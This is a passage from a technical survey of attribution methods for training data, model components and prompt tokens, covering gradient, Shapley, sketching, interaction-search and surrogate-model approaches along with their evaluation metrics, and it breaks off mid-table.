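Its derivative with respect to $v_1$ is $1 - v_2$, which is 0 when both sentences are present. The gradient gives both sentences a score of 0 and predicts no change even when both are deleted, just as the leave-one-out effects do.

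Integrated gradients, the input attribution method that Shah and colleagues adapted to components, averages the derivative along a path instead of taking it at one end. If the path brings in all the units together, from none to all, the score is

$w_i = \displaystyle\int_0^1 \dfrac{\partial f}{\partial v_i}(t, t, \dots, t)\,dt$

In the example, the derivative at point $t$ is $1-t$, which averages 0.5, so each sentence gets a score of 0.5, the same as from the regression on random masks. The scores from this integral always add up to the difference between the output with every unit and the output with none, because the integral of a rate of change is the total change. They therefore predict the output correctly at both ends of the path. But when one sentence remains, they predict 0.5 and the output is 1.

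*Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) applies this idea to training data. Its baseline, the counterpart of the black image, is a dataset with the same training inputs but different labels. The method gradually moves the labels from their baseline values to their real ones. At each point, it computes how a small change in each label would shift the best-fitting parameters, and how that shift would affect the loss on a test example. Adding up these effects along the path gives each training example a score, and the scores sum to the difference in that loss between the model trained on the real labels and the model trained on the baseline labels.

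The calculation needs an inverse Hessian and a model fitted to the labels at every point, though Yang and colleagues say a few points are enough. They also prove that the influence function is the special case with a single step. For squared error, the influence function's implicit baseline replaces each label with the model's own prediction. If the model already fits a training example perfectly, the label equals its baseline, so the example gets a score of 0 for every test example. That looks like a serious flaw for networks that fit nearly all of their training data.

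Yang and colleagues illustrate it with a curve fitted to a few points. Removing one training point leaves the curve unchanged because its neighbours hold the curve in place, so a score of 0 correctly predicts the effect of removing that point alone. They call this score counterintuitive because the point lies close to the test example and belongs to the group that supports the prediction there. The path method instead divides the whole group's credit among its points. It also represents removal by changing an example's label, which leaves the example in the training set. Yang and colleagues report better results than TRAK and influence functions, both in data attribution and in finding mislabelled examples, but anyone who wants to predict the effects of deletions would still need to test the scores against actual deletions.

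### Matching the gradient to the intervention

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested both kinds of gradient score against every single-component ablation in flyvis, a network small enough to allow it. Flyvis models how a fruit fly sees motion. Its wiring follows a map of the fly's brain, with 64 cell types and 604 kinds of connection between them. In ten trained versions of the network, Dhawan disabled each kind of connection in turn and measured the effect on two behaviours: the response to moving stripes, and a reversed response to stripes that keep swapping light and dark.

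He used zero, mean and counterfactual ablation, taking the means from movies that ran in other directions and the counterfactual signals, frame by frame, from the other behaviour's movie. He then computed gradient scores built either for zero ablation or for the ablation rule in use. For edge attribution patching, the first-order method, matching the score to the rule means subtracting a term for the replacement signal. The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects, averaged over both behaviours.

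| Removal rule | Patching, built for zero ablation | Patching, matched | Integrated gradients, built for zero ablation | Integrated gradients, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.89 | (same) | 0.70 | (same) |
| Mean over other movies | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Signal from the other behaviour | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

Scores built for the wrong ablation rule were almost useless for predicting the overall order of effects, but that order includes hundreds of connections that barely matter. The mismatch did much less harm when identifying the most important connections. Given a random connection from the true top 20 and a random one from the rest, even the mismatched scores ranked the top-20 connection higher more than 91% of the time. Either version was therefore good enough for finding candidates to test, but predicting effects required the matched scores. Even those put only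 about 13 of the true top 20 in their own top 20 under mean ablation.

Integrated gradients was meant to improve on a single derivative, but it did worse here because of how the connections were tested. Dhawan disabled one connection at a time and left the other 603 intact, so the network stayed close to its normal state, where the single derivative applies. Integrated gradients averaged over states in which all 604 connections were weakened together. He points out that this differs from following a separate path for each connection. Averaging along a path helps when the path passes through states like those in the test, and can hurt otherwise.

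### How far the straight line reaches

For language models, Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured how large a change can be before the first-order estimate fails. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as combinations of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. To find the features behind a behaviour, researchers often select those whose activity correlates with it, then intervene on them. Guo and colleagues compared the changes these correlations imply with those that gradients predict, using four language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, and eleven tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition.

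In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the feature that an association-based method ranked first barely changed this, while zeroing the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. One backward pass predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues chose the example afterwards to show a contrast, but the gap was also large on average. When they pushed the activations slightly along a feature's direction, the correlation-based estimates were typically more than a hundred times too large. The median ratio of the real effect to the gradient's prediction was between 1.000 and 1.001 in all four models.

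That near-perfect agreement was for steps of a quarter of a standard deviation, small enough that a derivative should be accurate. Guo and colleagues then increased the step to the largest activation observed for each feature, and the gradient still had the right sign for nearly all feature-task pairs. At five times that size, the real effect per unit of change differed from the prediction by more than half of the predicted value for most pairs.

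Zeroing a feature changes it, at any one position in the text, by no more than its current activation. Ordinary ablations should therefore mostly stay within the range where the gradient's sign is reliable, and direct tests support this. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the correlation-based predictions. This comparison slightly overstates the gradient's advantage, because the correlation-based method used only the last position in the text, where many features were never active. It therefore often predicted exactly zero, which Guo and colleagues counted as a miss.

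Changing many units at once also takes the model far from its intact state. Dhawan kept only the top-ranked connections in flyvis, zeroed the rest, and checked whether the network still gave roughly the right direction and strength of motion on at least six of eight clips. When edge attribution patching ranked the connections, the network typically needed all 604 kinds. With integrated gradients, it needed 320. Ranking the connections by their measured effects also took 320, so better estimates of single removals would not have helped much. Some of the difficulty may come from the disruption of zeroing hundreds of signals together. But measuring the effect of each connection alone, however accurately, doesn't show how connections work in combination.

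### Sketching the higher-order terms

Higher derivatives do capture the interactions that the gradient misses. For the two sentences that state the same fact, let $u_i = 1 - v_i$ be the amount of sentence $i$ that has been removed. The output is then $1 - u_1u_2$. Its first-order terms are zero, and its one second-order term gives the right answer for every deletion. The obstacle is the number of terms, since a million training examples form about 500 billion pairs and far more triples.

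Gunn's solution is to estimate the sums of these terms without ever listing them. In his setting the units are training examples, and the output as a function of the removal weights is a Taylor series:

$f(u) = \displaystyle\sum_{r\ge 0}\big\langle T^{(r)},\, u^{\otimes r}\big\rangle$

Here $T^{(r)}$ is a table of order-$r$ coefficients with $n^r$ entries, one for every ordered choice of $r$ examples. The angle brackets mean multiplying each entry by the removal weights of its $r$ examples and summing the results. When a set of examples is deleted completely, only entries whose examples all belong to that set contribute to the sum.

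Gunn sketches the tables by picking a random direction $\psi$, which assigns a random complex number to every training example, and setting the removal weights to $z\psi$, where $z$ remains a symbol. Training runs as usual, except that each quantity is a polynomial in $z$, cut off after the first few powers. At the end, the coefficient of $z^r$ in the output is a random weighted sum of the whole table $T^{(r)}$. One such sum gives little information, but a researcher who has stored many of them can later combine them to estimate the entries for any small set of examples.

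Gunn proves that this works if the output is stable, meaning that

$\|T^{(r)}\|_F \le \dfrac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$ for every $B > 0$ and every $r \ge 1$

The left side is the overall size of the table, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. $\alpha$ describes how sensitive the output is to changes in the data. If $\alpha(B)$ is finite for a large $B$, the tables shrink quickly as $r$ grows, so we can safely ignore the high orders. When $d$ examples are deleted, the prediction is off by at most $\varepsilon\,\alpha(4\sqrt{d})$ with probability $1-\delta$. The number of sketched training runs grows as $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, up to smaller factors, so halving the error takes about four times as many runs.

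Besides its treatment of groups, the scheme has two advantages over MAGIC. First, a user can choose the output after the compute-intensive part of the calculation. Gunn gives the example of a model that produces a picture resembling an artist's work. Someone could look up all of that artist's pictures in the training set and ask how probable the output would have been without them. Second, more computation can reduce the scheme's error, whereas an additive predictor has some error that no amount of computation removes.

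The guarantee takes a lot of compute, though. With $\varepsilon = 1/16$ and a 5% chance of failure, the settings in Gunn's proof require roughly 160,000 training runs, each slower than normal because of the polynomials. That is about half as many networks as Ilyas and colleagues trained for datamodels on CIFAR-10.

Gunn's test used 500. He trained microgpt, a minimal language model, on a list of names for 1,000 steps, then deleted the 18 names that contain the letter "x" and predicted the loss on the name "max". The second- and third-order sketches predicted it more accurately than the linear one, and the coefficients shrank faster than the proof requires. He had modified Adam much as Engstrom and colleagues did, and replaced one of the network's functions with a smoother one. He calls the experiments extremely minimal and did not examine how stability changes with model or dataset size,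 which will determine whether the method is useful at larger scales.

### From training data to prompts

Liaw and colleagues applied Gunn's stability condition and random polynomial directions to the tokens of a prompt. This is the clearest case so far of an estimator being transferred from one kind of attribution to another, though the mathematics was easier to transfer than the removal rule. In training, the natural way to partly remove an example is to reduce its weight. For prompts, some forms of partial removal give unstable outputs, so Liaw and colleagues had to check stability again for the attention mask described earlier.

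They also ask for less. The output is fixed in advance, and the goal is to estimate the effect of deleting each of $n$ tokens on its own. Using Gunn's sketch directly for this would take about $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ evaluations of the model. Liaw and colleagues reduce the number to

$O\!\left(\min\left\{n,\; \dfrac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\}\right)$

for a fixed probability of success. The $n$ is there because deleting every token in turn is always an option.

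The method is more efficient because it sketches the gradient of the output instead of the output. Backpropagation gives a separate derivative for every token with little extra computation. For polynomials, each token's derivative is therefore a random sum over only the table entries that involve that token. The first-order terms are exact, and the higher-order ones contain less random noise. Liaw and colleagues also show that the noise can be large for only a few tokens. Their algorithm estimates which tokens those are and directly measures the effect of deleting them.

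They prove that no method of this type can do better, apart from a constant factor. The proof uses outputs that are quadratic in the removal weights, $f(u) = u^{\top}Au$, where $A$ is an unknown matrix and deleting token $i$ alone reveals its diagonal entry $A_{ii}$. Every evaluation amounts to multiplying $A$ by a few vectors. Finding all the diagonal entries to within $\varepsilon$ that way takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ evaluations, or $n$ if that is smaller. The bound treats the model as a black box that returns outputs and derivatives, so a method that uses the model's internal structure might need fewer evaluations.

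The experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and a prompt of 12 short news items, with a question about a ceramic coating that only the seventh item answers. Liaw and colleagues measured the effect of deleting the seventh item directly, because its gradient was the obvious one to check, and sketched the other 11 with that item left in place. They ran 128 trials of eight sketches each. They checked stability only for the first four orders of coefficients, where the new sketches varied less from trial to trial than Gunn's did with the same compute.

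With 12 items, as they note, it may be faster to delete each one in turn. The constants in their proof mean that the guarantee only saves evaluations on much longer prompts. For $\varepsilon = 1/16$ and a 5% chance of failure, the algorithm calls for nearly 15,000 evaluations, so it saves none on prompts with fewer units than that. Eight sketches worked on this prompt, although the guarantee doesn't cover so few. A handful of real deletions could check whether so few would also work on a long prompt, where several passages depend on one another.

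## When do additive scores give the wrong prediction?

An additive predictor makes wrong predictions when a unit's effect depends on which other units are removed. This happens in the earlier example, where two sentences state the same fact and the output is 0 only if both are removed. The table compares the measured outputs for this example with predictions from four sets of scores.

| Units kept | Measured output | Leave-one-out (0 each, base 1) | Shapley (0.5 each, base 0) | Regression on masks that keep half (0.5 each, base 0.25) | Regression on masks that keep 90% (0.1 each, base 0.81) |
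|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.01 |
| Only one | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

Every column contains at least one error, and choosing other scores would not avoid this. Removing the first sentence changes the output by 0 if the second sentence is present and by 1 if it is absent, but an additive predictor uses the same number in both cases.

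The best compromise depends on which masks the predictor has to cover. If a mask keeps each sentence independently with probability $p$, the best-fitting score for each is $1-p$, because a sentence matters only when the other one is missing. With $p = 0.5$, the fit explains two-thirds of the variance in the output ($R^2 = 2/3$). With $p = 0.9$, the average squared error falls from 0.063 to 0.008, but $R^2$ also falls, to 0.18. Nearly all the variation in the output then comes from the 1% of masks that drop both sentences, where the prediction is 0.81 and the true output is 0.

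COAR's masks keep 90% or 95% of the components, while ContextCite's keep about half of the sentences. Two redundant filters would therefore each get a score of about 0.1 or 0.05, and two redundant sentences would each get 0.5, even if removing one or both had the same effect on the output in both cases.

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* derives this shift for any smooth output whose third-order effects are small:

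$w_i \approx \dfrac{\partial f}{\partial v_i}(\mathbf{1}) - (1-p)\displaystyle\sum_j H_{ij} + \dfrac{1-2p}{2}H_{ii}$

Here $H$ holds the second derivatives of the output with respect to the mask entries, so $H_{ij}$ measures how units $i$ and $j$ interact. For the two sentences, the gradient is 0, $H_{12} = -1$ and the diagonal is 0, which gives $1-p$ again. When all the second derivatives are small, the gradient term is almost all that remains, and regression, influence functions and leave-one-out should agree. They did in a small classification test, where leave-one-out retraining had a correlation of 0.98 with regression scores and 0.97 with influence functions.

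### Duplicate data, backup heads and repeated evidence

If the two units are copies of one training image, the table describes a model that learns what it needs from either copy. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a case like this in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*. They trained small transformers to chain three arithmetic steps, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. The training data came in 12 groups, and two groups taught each step a given chain needed. Removing one group from the full set left the pool of distinct examples unchanged, so every exact leave-one-out score was 0.

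They then used different scores to choose four groups to train on. The groups chosen by leave-one-out scores covered all the necessary steps only 10% of the time, no better than groups chosen at random. A regression with terms for pairs and triples of groups found a complete set every time. Real datasets rarely consist entirely of pairs of duplicates, but this extreme case shows that leave-one-out effects can be useless for choosing data even when they are measured perfectly.

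Researchers call the equivalent in components self-repair. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and others traced how GPT-2-small picks the recipient's name in sentences about giving, a task Li and Janson later used. A few attention heads copy the name to the output. When the researchers disabled those heads, others that had contributed little began copying it. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and others found that disabling one attention layer of a language model made another layer compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation.

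Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled individual heads in several families of models and found self-repair on ordinary text too. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, and on some it overshot the original effect. So a head's leave-one-out effect is often smaller than its contribution in the intact model, by an amount that is hard to predict. The table of outputs also doesn't show whether a head was already doing the job or does it only when another head is disabled.

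For inputs, *SPEX* gives an example in which LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B correctly described a picture of a dog playing with a basketball. The units were patches of the picture. Patches showing different parts of the dog were partly redundant, so their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. But the dog and the ball together supported the description much more than the sum of their separate effects would predict.

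Additive scores err in the other direction when two units produce an effect only in combination. If the output is 1 when both units are present and 0 otherwise, each has a leave-one-out effect of 1, and adding these effects predicts an output of −1 instead of 0 when both are removed. Language has many such combinations. In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", removing "never" turns praise into criticism. An additive method gives "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, although either word without the other would usually count against a film.

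### Shapley and Banzhaf values as summaries of one curve

Many scores differ only in which of the other units they assume to be present. Suppose each of the other units stays with probability $t$, and let $g_i(t)$ be the average change in the output when unit $i$ joins them:

$g_i(t) = \displaystyle\sum_{S \not\ni i} t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-1-|S|}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of units that leaves out unit $i$, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the units in $S$ remain. Heidari and colleagues show how to read three familiar scores off this curve:

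- The leave-one-out effect is $g_i(1)$, with all the other units present.
- The Banzhaf value is $g_i(1/2)$, which counts every set of other units equally.
- The Shapley value is the area under the curve from 0 to 1. It also equals the average change when unit $i$ joins, if the units arrive one at a time in random order.

A regression on masks that keep each unit independently with probability $p$ gives $g_i(p)$, so fitted scores also lie on the curve. For the two sentences, the curve is $1-t$, and the Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 0.5. The two values differ when there are more copies. With ten sentences stating the same fact, the curve is $(1-t)^9$, and each sentence has a Shapley value of 0.1, a Banzhaf value of about 0.002 and a leave-one-out effect of 0. All three numbers are correct summaries of the same $f$. The Shapley value is 0.1 because the ten sentences share a total credit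 of 1, and the Banzhaf value is much smaller because a random mask rarely drops the other nine.

If effects are additive, every curve is flat and the three scores agree, so a gap between a unit's leave-one-out effect and its Banzhaf value is a sign of interactions. Agreement doesn't rule out interactions, because they can cancel. For example, a unit that raises the output by 1 alongside a second unit and lowers it by 1 alongside a third has a flat curve at 0, but it changes the output whenever exactly one of those two is present.

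### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies what a user can infer about a model from its attribution scores alone. Its theorems cover input attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output over a baseline set of inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, have both properties.

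The user wants to know how the output behaves as one feature moves slightly from its current value, for example whether it rises or falls. Any rule that decides this from the scores has a specificity, its worst-case chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and a sensitivity, its worst-case chance of rejecting it when the alternative is true. The main theorem is that

$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$

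Tossing a coin already achieves equality, so no rule based on these scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant with an income of 50,000 a 0.6 chance of approval, and the baseline applicant, with an income of 20,000, a chance of 0.3. Completeness fixes the score for income at the difference, 0.3. But a flexible model could give these same two predictions whether the chance of approval rises or falls with income near 50,000, and the score would be 0.3 either way. The proof constructs such models for any local behaviour and any score. It assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, and that the class of models includes piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

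A worst-case theorem might not matter much in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For a family of simple curves, $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, the sign of any complete and linear score disagreed with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested how well attribution methods predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

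The recommended approach is to test the model directly. To find out whether ten pixels of a watermark affect an output, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect a real effect over 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too steeply with the input.

The theorem does not rule out the narrower claim that a predictor fitted to ablations is accurate for one model on a stated distribution of masks. Anyone can test this claim on masks held out from the fit. In the loan example, the score of 0.3 correctly predicts what happens if the applicant's income is replaced by 20,000, but it is not a prediction about an income of 51,000. Narrowing the claim is a good defence of the predictor, but it gives up an interpretation that many users want. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria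 had no effect on survival, which is a claim about specific changes and needs its own test.

As stated, the theorems don't cover masks over training data or components, because they require a feature with a continuous range of values. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would also work for discrete features with more than a few values, but a mask entry has only two. With a single unit, a complete score is exactly the effect of removing that unit, so the theorems can't apply.

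Additive scores can also give the wrong prediction with two units, whether these are training images, attention heads or sentences. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one unit is present and 0 otherwise. Both Shapley values are 0, as they would be if the output were always 0, yet removing either unit when both are present changes the output from 0 to 1. The Banzhaf values, and therefore the scores from a regression on equally likely masks, are also 0 in both cases. Testing on held-out masks would still distinguish the two cases, because the additive predictor would be exact for the constant output and explain none of the variance in the other.

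The theorems might apply to gradual changes, such as increasing a training example's weight or a head's activation by 10%, since these quantities are continuous. Whether they do depends on whether the output can follow enough different curves as the quantity changes. That seems likely for activations, because the rest of the network is a flexible function of them. It is less clear for the weight of a single training example, which affects the output only through training.

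### Searching for the interactions that matter

If a sum of separate effects isn't enough, the obvious remedy is to add terms for groups of units. One standard way to do this is the Fourier expansion over masks:

$f(S) = \displaystyle\sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\,F(T)$

Each group of units $T$ has one coefficient $F(T)$. Its term has a plus sign if the mask keeps an even number of the group's members and a minus sign if it keeps an odd number. For the two redundant sentences, the constant term is 3/4, and the coefficients for the first sentence, the second and the pair are all −1/4. Over equally likely masks, each term except the constant contributes its squared coefficient to the variance. The two single-sentence terms therefore account for two-thirds of the variance, which gives the $R^2$ of 2/3.

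The expansion is exact, and other scores can be computed from it. For example, the Banzhaf value of unit $i$ is $-2F(\{i\})$. But $n$ units have $2^n$ coefficients, and with 1,000 units there are about 166 million for groups of three alone. *SPEX* avoids listing them all by relying on sparsity (most coefficients are close to zero) and low degree (the large ones mostly belong to small groups, usually with fewer than five members).

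The method chooses its masks so that the coefficients merge into a few hundred sums. Because large coefficients are rare, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient. To find out which group that coefficient belongs to, the method repeats the measurement with different sets of mask entries flipped. The coefficient's sign reverses when an odd number of the group's members are flipped, so the pattern of signs across these measurements identifies the group. The method chooses the sets using an error-correcting code, so it can tolerate some noise in the measurements.

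SPEX tests this on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, checking predictions on 10,000 random masks for each text. On long inputs, its fits reconstructed the outputs up to 20% better than additive methods did. Methods that list every interaction were competitive on short inputs but took too long on larger ones. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

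Another test used a changed version of the trolley problem, the thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Here the trolley is heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of the word "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar problem instead of the changed one.

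In a 2026 overview, Butler and colleagues describe a follow-up that distinguishes between the two explanations. Replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. This is stronger evidence than the fit alone, because replacing words with synonyms is a different intervention from the masking used to find the interaction. The result still comes from one prompt, and changing four other prominent words would show whether the effect is specific to these four.

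### Boosted trees on all three kinds of unit

SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for an input with 100 units. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this by a factor of about ten using a third regularity, called hierarchy. When a group has a large coefficient, its subgroups usually do too. They checked this on 20 examples each of sentiment analysis and image captioning. For each group among the largest coefficients, they removed one member at a time and found that the remaining group was also among the largest more than 80% of the time on average.

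Hierarchy makes gradient-boosted trees a good surrogate. A decision tree predicts the output from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the mask keeps unit 7 and then whether it keeps unit 12. Boosting adds many small trees, fitting each to the errors left by the ones before. A branch with three questions can represent an interaction of three units, and a tree tends to find that interaction if the first question already reduces the error. ProxySPEX fits the trees to outputs under random masks, converts the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in two of the tests.

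The same strategy fails when an interaction comes without lower-order effects. If the output is 1 when exactly one of two units is present, splitting on either unit alone doesn't reduce the error, so the fitting procedure has no basis for choosing either as the first split. In simulations, Butler and colleagues found that boosted trees did poorly on sparse functions without a hierarchy of effects.

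On three text datasets and one that paired images with captions, ProxySPEX's $R^2$ was about 15% to 25% higher than the lasso's on average. The gap widened with more masks because the lasso stopped improving, as expected if its remaining error came from interactions. Removing the units that ProxySPEX ranked as most influential also changed the output over 20% more than removing those the lasso ranked highest. But the experiments used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks, or roughly 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 sentences, while ContextCite gets useful scores from 32. Someone who wants a quick ranking of sentences may reasonably accept the additive error.

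For training data, Butler and colleagues reused the 300,000 masks and measured margins that Ilyas and colleagues had collected for CIFAR-10, instead of training new networks. They fitted the trees for 60 test pictures, six from each class. The strongest redundant pairs were mostly near-identical images. The strongest synergies, where images have more effect together than separately, often involved different classes. One car picture depended on the combination of a sports car with a similar low body and two trucks that shared the pictured car's boxy shape and horizontal stripe.

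These examples are plausible, but they don't show how much the interactions improve predictive accuracy. Additive datamodels already predicted average margins almost perfectly on random halves of the training set, so there is little room for improvement there. Interactions between near-duplicates should matter more when someone deletes a whole cluster of them. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for separating synergy from redundancy is a heuristic. In one case it labelled two redundant bird images as a synergy.

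The experiment on components used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 231 multiple-choice questions about American history. Butler and colleagues took three neighbouring layers at a time, which together have 96 attention heads, and zeroed 5,000 random subsets of the heads. The output function was the model's accuracy on 120 of the questions. Collecting the measurements took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. They then used the fitted trees to choose which heads to keep, and tested the reduced models on the other 111 questions. These models were more accurate than those chosen with the lasso and than the best of 5,000 random subsets, at every level of pruning and in all three parts of the network. Butler and colleagues later added that pruning this way can make the model more accurate on the task than it was with all its heads.

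The heads contributed mostly independently in layers 1 to 3, but interactions accounted for a much larger share of the variation in later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. The removal rule may explain part of this increase. After zeroing some heads, the researchers scaled up the remaining heads in that layer to compensate, so each head's contribution depended on how many others remained. But they applied the same scaling in the early layers, so it can't explain the increase by itself.

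### Curved surrogates for training data

Someone who only wants accurate predictions doesn't have to name the interactions at all. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* predicts the output for a new mask by comparing it with the masks already measured:

$g(v) = \displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{m} \theta_j \exp\!\big(-\gamma\, d(v, v^{(j)})\big)$

Here $d$ is the number of units on which two masks differ, so similar masks have the most influence on the prediction. The units are either whole training tasks or worked examples in a prompt. The table gives the linear datamodeling score for this kernel surrogate and for an additive one, averaged over five runs.

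| Setting | Additive | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, modular addition | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Small transformer, modular quadratic | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, examples of sentiment labels | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B, examples of coin-flip puzzles | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Simulated robot arm, ten tasks | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The kernel did better in every setting, though its score for modular addition varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.12). The relative gain was smallest for the robot arm, where the additive surrogate was already good.

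Fitting the kernel took no longer than fitting the additive surrogate, about one or two minutes in the tests. That speed depends on estimating the result of training on each subset from gradients at the starting parameters instead of actually training. The estimates were off by 0.4% to 2.4% on average in four settings. Unlike the additive surrogate, the kernel doesn't provide a simple score for each unit, because its coefficients are for the measured masks, not for individual units. To rank units, the researchers had to average the kernel's predictions over many random subsets containing each unit.

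They also found that how well an additive surrogate fits a model depends on how the model is trained. With ordinary gradient descent on the quadratic task, the curvature of the loss grew throughout training, and the additive surrogate's score eventually fell to 0.01. Two training methods that limit curvature kept the score fairly steady. The kernel surrogate continued to fit well under all three methods.

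Heidari and colleagues use a different structure, which suits redundancy particularly well. Their simplest predictor is a sum of $R$ products:

$g(v) = \displaystyle\sum_{r=1}^{R}\prod_{i=1}^{n}(\alpha_{ri} + \beta_{ri}v_i)$

Suppose the output is 1 when at least one of ten duplicates remains, and 0 otherwise. Writing this function as a sum over groups of duplicates takes 1,023 terms, up to a ten-way interaction. Writing it as a sum of products takes two terms: $1 - (1-v_1)(1-v_2)\cdots(1-v_{10})$, where $v_i$ is 1 if duplicate $i$ remains and 0 if it is removed. Limiting the number of products therefore still allows this function, whereas limiting the size of interactions would exclude it. A second version, called a tensor train, replaces the sum of products with a chain of small matrices, one for each unit.

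They tested both on a version of the arithmetic task with 24 groups of training data. Three interchangeable groups taught each step that depended on the choice of data. In the table, prediction error is the squared error on new random masks divided by the variance of the output, so an error of 1 is no better than always predicting the mean. The last two columns give the typical error, after fitting to 1,024 masks, in predicting how the output changes when groups are removed from the full set.

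| Predictor | Prediction error, 512 masks | Prediction error, 1,024 masks | Removing all groups for one step | Removing one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups kept | 0.934 | 0.918 | 3.70 | 0.56 |
| Additive | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 | 1.18 |
| Additive plus pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 | 0.96 |
| Kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 | 1.01 |
| Sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 | 0.78 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 | 0.56 |

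Doubling the number of measurements barely helped the additive predictor, so most of its error must come from its additive form. The last column shows that tests that remove one unit at a time can mislead. A predictor that only counts the groups, without using their identities, did as well there as the tensor train and much better than the additive predictor. With three copies of everything, removing one group changes very little, so a predictor can score well by predicting almost no change. Removing all the groups for one step shows which predictors capture the redundancy.

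The gains depend on choosing a suitable structure. A third version, which arranges the units in a tree, had a prediction error of 0.766 with 1,024 masks, worse than the additive predictor. The tensor train works best when redundant units are next to each other in the chain. In this experiment, the researchers knew which groups taught the same step and could base an ordering on that, but with an ordinary dataset they would usually have to guess. Better predictions also didn't always lead to better choices. With 1,024 masks, the tensor train's top recommendation for a three-group training set covered every necessary step in eight of ten cases, while a regression with terms for pairs and triples did so in all ten.

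Results on ordinary fine-tuning were more modest. When Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on different subsets of facts about sport and music, the sum of products raised $R^2$ on new subsets from 0.58 to 0.67, and averaging several such fits raised it to 0.73. Adding pair terms to the additive predictor didn't help. On a news classification task, the tensor train estimated Shapley values with a median error of 0.33, compared with 0.36 for the additive predictor. With other numbers of measurements, simpler polynomials and kernels tended to do better. Every measurement in these experiments is a fine-tuning run, so the units are at most a few dozen groups of examples, not the 50,000 separate images of the original datamodels.

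## How are the predictions tested, and can scores be compared across the three kinds?

Tests of attribution methods compare predicted outputs with outputs measured on masks that played no part in computing the scores. Most published figures come from four tests:

- The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between predicted and measured outputs over random masks. It is 1 when the two lists are in the same order, whatever the numbers are.
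- The Pearson correlation also depends on the spacing between the numbers.
- $R^2$ is 1 minus the squared prediction error divided by the variance of the measured outputs. Always predicting the mean gives 0, and larger errors give a negative value.
- The top-$k$ drop is the fall in the output after removing the $k$ units with the highest scores.

Park and colleagues introduced LDS in 2023 because they found the existing checks on data attribution unsatisfactory. Looking at the top-ranked examples is subjective. Exact leave-one-out effects or Shapley values would be a better standard, but they take too much compute for large models. Results on a practical task, such as finding mislabelled examples, may depend on details of the task. LDS applies to any method that scores training examples, since the scores of the examples kept add up to a prediction. In their tests, Park and colleagues drew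 100 random halves of the training set, trained five models on each half and averaged the correlation over 2,000 test examples.

A made-up case with four masks shows how the first three tests can disagree.

| | Mask 1 | Mask 2 | Mask 3 | Mask 4 | LDS | Pearson | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | −1 | −2 | −3 | −10 | | | |
| Predictor A | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −0.85 |
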